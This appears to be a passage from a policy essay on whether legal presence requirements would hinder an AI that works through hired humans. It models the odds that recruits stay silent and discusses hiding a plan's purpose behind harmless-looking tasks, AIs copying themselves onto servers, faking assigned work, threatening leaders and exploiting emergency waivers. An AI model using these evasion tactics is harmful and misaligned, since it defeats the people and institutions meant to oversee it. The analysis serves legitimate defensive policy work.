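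### How many recruits will keep quiet?

The median task on RentAHuman in February paid $25. At that price, 1,000 recruits would cost $25,000, which wouldn't be much of an obstacle to an AI that could earn or steal money.

Keeping them quiet would be harder. Suppose each recruit reports the AI's approach to the authorities with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* recruits reports it is

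(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each recruit has a 1% chance (*p*) of reporting the AI, the chance that all 1,000 keep quiet is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. On average, ten would report it. Even with only 69 recruits, the chance that all keep quiet is slightly below half.

| Recruits | Each reports with probability 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
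| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

*Chance that nobody reports the AI*

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and they depend on what the recruits see. If each recruit only collects a parcel or photographs a building, almost none may think there is anything to report. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of reporting, there would be a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 recruits did.

An AI can hide its purpose more easily for some acts than for others. A worker who delivers an envelope needn't know what is inside, but someone who poses as another person in front of a notary or sells his vote knows he is acting dishonestly. Rules that require a person to give a real name or swear an oath therefore make the person more likely to report the request than rules that only require someone to turn up.

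The calculation also leaves out people who refuse. If one person in ten accepts, the AI has to approach 10,000 people to find 1,000 recruits. If each person approached has a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be about 100 reports.

However, a report may not expose the AI. The police might see only a complaint about a strange parcel. If 1% of recruits report and one report in 100 leads investigators to the AI, each recruit has a 0.01% chance of exposing it, and the AI has a 90% chance of using 1,000 recruits without being exposed. Investigators can also take years to reach a recruit. They searched Christina Chapman's house about three years after her contact first wrote to her.

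Recruits might not act independently either, since a news story could make hundreds of them suspicious on the same day. For a given average rate of reporting, this correlation makes complete secrecy more likely, because reports tend to come together or not at all. Shared mistakes helped the impostor in the key-holder calculation for a similar reason.

The claim that needing people's cooperation is likely to expose the AI is convincing when a plan requires many people who can see that something is wrong. It is much weaker when the plan requires only ten people, or a thousand who each see a single task that looks harmless.

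### When technology removes a cost

In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden explains why the difficulty of doing something can protect people much as a legal rule does. American court files often contain private information, such as Social Security numbers. When the files were on paper, anyone looking for this information had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid such searches.

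Surden calls such an obstacle a *latent structural constraint*. It comes from the technology of the time, and nobody designed it as protection, unlike a fence that a landowner builds to keep people out. A legal right gives other people a duty not to do something, and an obstacle that reliably stops them from doing it has much the same result for the person it protects. But when courts put searchable files online, that protection disappeared even though no legislature had repealed anything.

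Presence requirements hinder a distant wrongdoer partly by creating tasks that the law doesn't mention. He has to find strangers, explain what they should do, answer their questions and check their work. An AI could write to a thousand people at once and reply to each of them at any hour. The law on witnesses would therefore protect Anna less, even though it would stay the same.

A recruit would still have to give up an afternoon, a camera may still record his face, and he may still go to prison. These burdens fall on him however fast the AI works, so better software wouldn't necessarily reduce them.

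Surden suggests that lawmakers look for interests protected only by a practical obstacle before a new technology removes that obstacle. They can then replace it with a law aimed more precisely at harmful conduct, since the obstacle also blocks harmless conduct. For instance, they could require anyone who buys property on an AI's instructions to disclose that, without making every buyer visit an office.

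One weakness of such a disclosure law is that it would threaten punishment without making violations impossible. Surden illustrates the difference with speeding. A speed limit threatens drivers with a fine but lets them break it, while a device can stop the car from going above 100 miles per hour. The AI can't go to prison, so the threat of punishment would have to deter mainly the people it uses.

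### Adding a cost on purpose

Engineers sometimes put an obstacle back after technology has removed it. In *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle describe a stock exchange called IEX that sends every electronic trade through 38 miles of coiled cable. The cable delays each order by 350 microseconds, which most investors wouldn't notice, but which takes away some of the advantage of traders who profit by being slightly faster than everyone else.

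An iPhone also makes its user wait longer after each wrong passcode. The owner may lose a few seconds, but a thief who has to try thousands of codes loses far more. Ohm and Frankle call this *desirable inefficiency*, meaning that a system solves a problem much less efficiently than it could in order to protect a value such as fairness or trust. They want regulators to study these designs and impose similar ones.

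They write about digital systems, but their reasoning also helps show when a visit is worth requiring. Both the cable and the passcode delay hinder a wrongdoer much more than an honest user. Requiring each applicant to visit a passport office does the same to someone who wants a thousand identities, because he needs a thousand people to make the journey that Maria makes once. It does little to hinder someone who wants one identity and has already found a willing recruit.

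The type of burden matters too. A waiting period frustrates a human applicant, but an AI can work on other things in the meantime. The wait mainly helps by giving someone time to notice an impersonation, as when NIST's providers notify Maria that somebody has enrolled in her name. A difficult puzzle would be an even worse safeguard, since an AI might find it easier than Maria would.

Lawmakers can adjust the burden of these requirements as conditions change. For example, they could let people sign ordinary documents from home but require anyone who acts for more than, say, twenty property owners to appear in person. This would burden fewer people than sending everybody back to the notary's office, but it would work only if registries compared their records. Otherwise, a recruit could stay below the limit in each one.

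### Three AIs in different positions

The same requirement can be a serious obstacle to one AI and irrelevant to another.

| | Acting secretly | Managing a firm openly | Advising a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in person? | Recruits | Employees | The ruler, officials and soldiers |
| Whom must the AI win over? | Each recruit | Mainly the owner | Mainly the ruler |
| What could stop it? | A recruit or official reports it | The owner, a lender or a regulator objects | The ruler stops listening, or others disobey |
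| What do presence requirements add? | A risk of exposure that grows with each recruit | Wages and delay | Very little |

#### An AI acting secretly

Each visit risks exposing a secret plan, but the plan may need few of them. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, an AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits a few allies and starts making money. To outsiders, this might look like people renting servers for a trading business. If each of ten allies had a 1% chance of reporting the AI, it would have about a 90% chance of staying secret.

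He also describes an AI that stays on its developer's servers and pretends to do its assigned work. It would need no recruits, and better server security would do more to stop it than a rule about witnesses.

#### An AI managing a firm

If Anna's company lets an AI run its business, Dina signs the contracts and Anna meets the officials who grant a factory permit. Neither has anything to hide. The AI might have aims it hasn't told them about, but each task they do for it would still be genuine and useful to the company.

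This is a problem for Lee's argument, because people report what looks suspicious to them. If customers want delivery drones, a factory that makes them looks like any other. An inspector who meets Anna learns who is responsible for the factory, but she may not know how the AI would use the drones if it could control them. The inspector would have to examine the software to find that out, and he can do that without meeting her.

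#### An AI advising a ruler

A president who trusts an AI can meet the generals himself, sign decrees by hand and swear any oath the law requires. Complying with presence requirements shows that he took part, but not whose judgement he followed. The AI may need to persuade only him. Karnofsky points out that it could also threaten political leaders.

The law still reserves some acts for people other than the president. He can't cast the voters' ballots or make up a legislative quorum by himself, and soldiers may refuse his orders. These limits depend on those people making their own decisions, but missile launch officers would carry out a genuine order even if an AI had recommended it.

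### Governments can waive the rules

During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, several American states temporarily let notaries work by video, England allowed video witnesses for wills, and the US House let members vote by proxy. Within months, governments relaxed rules that had lasted for generations. An AI with influence over a government could argue for similar changes in another emergency.

Those waivers kept humans in the process, since each will still needed two witnesses and each proxy vote came from a member of Congress. But a communication-only AI can imitate video, so the waivers weakened the part of the rule that would have stopped it.

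Many of the waivers also ended, including those for English wills and for proxy voting in the House. This is reassuring where a government wants to return to normal, but less so where a ruler benefits from the emergency.

Courts may reject a waiver of these requirements. The judge who blocked President Trump's proof-of-citizenship order found that the president has no authority to oversee elections. That order would have added a requirement, but the same reasoning should apply to an order that removed one. A ruling against such an order would protect people only while officials obeyed the judge.

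Lawmakers can make a rule harder to abuse by giving the power to waive it to someone who wouldn't benefit from the waiver. Under the 2023 rule on felony pleas by video, only the federal judiciary's governing body can declare the emergency that allows them. If an AI advised a president to move those hearings online, the president would still have to convince the judges.

### When nobody can undo a void act

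A court can declare an act void and still be unable to undo the act's effects. In 2024, a district court hearing a challenge by Texas held that the House had lacked a quorum when it passed its December 2022 spending bill. A Fifth Circuit panel reversed that ruling in 2025, but the full court sided with Texas in November 2026. By then the government had presumably spent most of the money. The ruling blocked only the provisions that Texas had challenged, and only for Texas.

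A wrongdoer may need much less time than that. For example, an AI that forges a board's approval of a payment only needs the bank to believe the forgery for an afternoon.

A wrongdoer can do less with an invalid will, because the estate usually isn't distributed until a court accepts the will. The same is partly true of land, since a buyer who intends to resell it must first get the purchase registered. Both steps give someone a chance to notice that a witness or notary was missing before the property is passed on.

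The protection therefore depends on when someone checks. A clerk who calls the witness before accepting the document might stop a fast theft, but the witness's evidence does little to stop one if it is first used in court. A bank could likewise hold large transfers for a day while it checks with a director.
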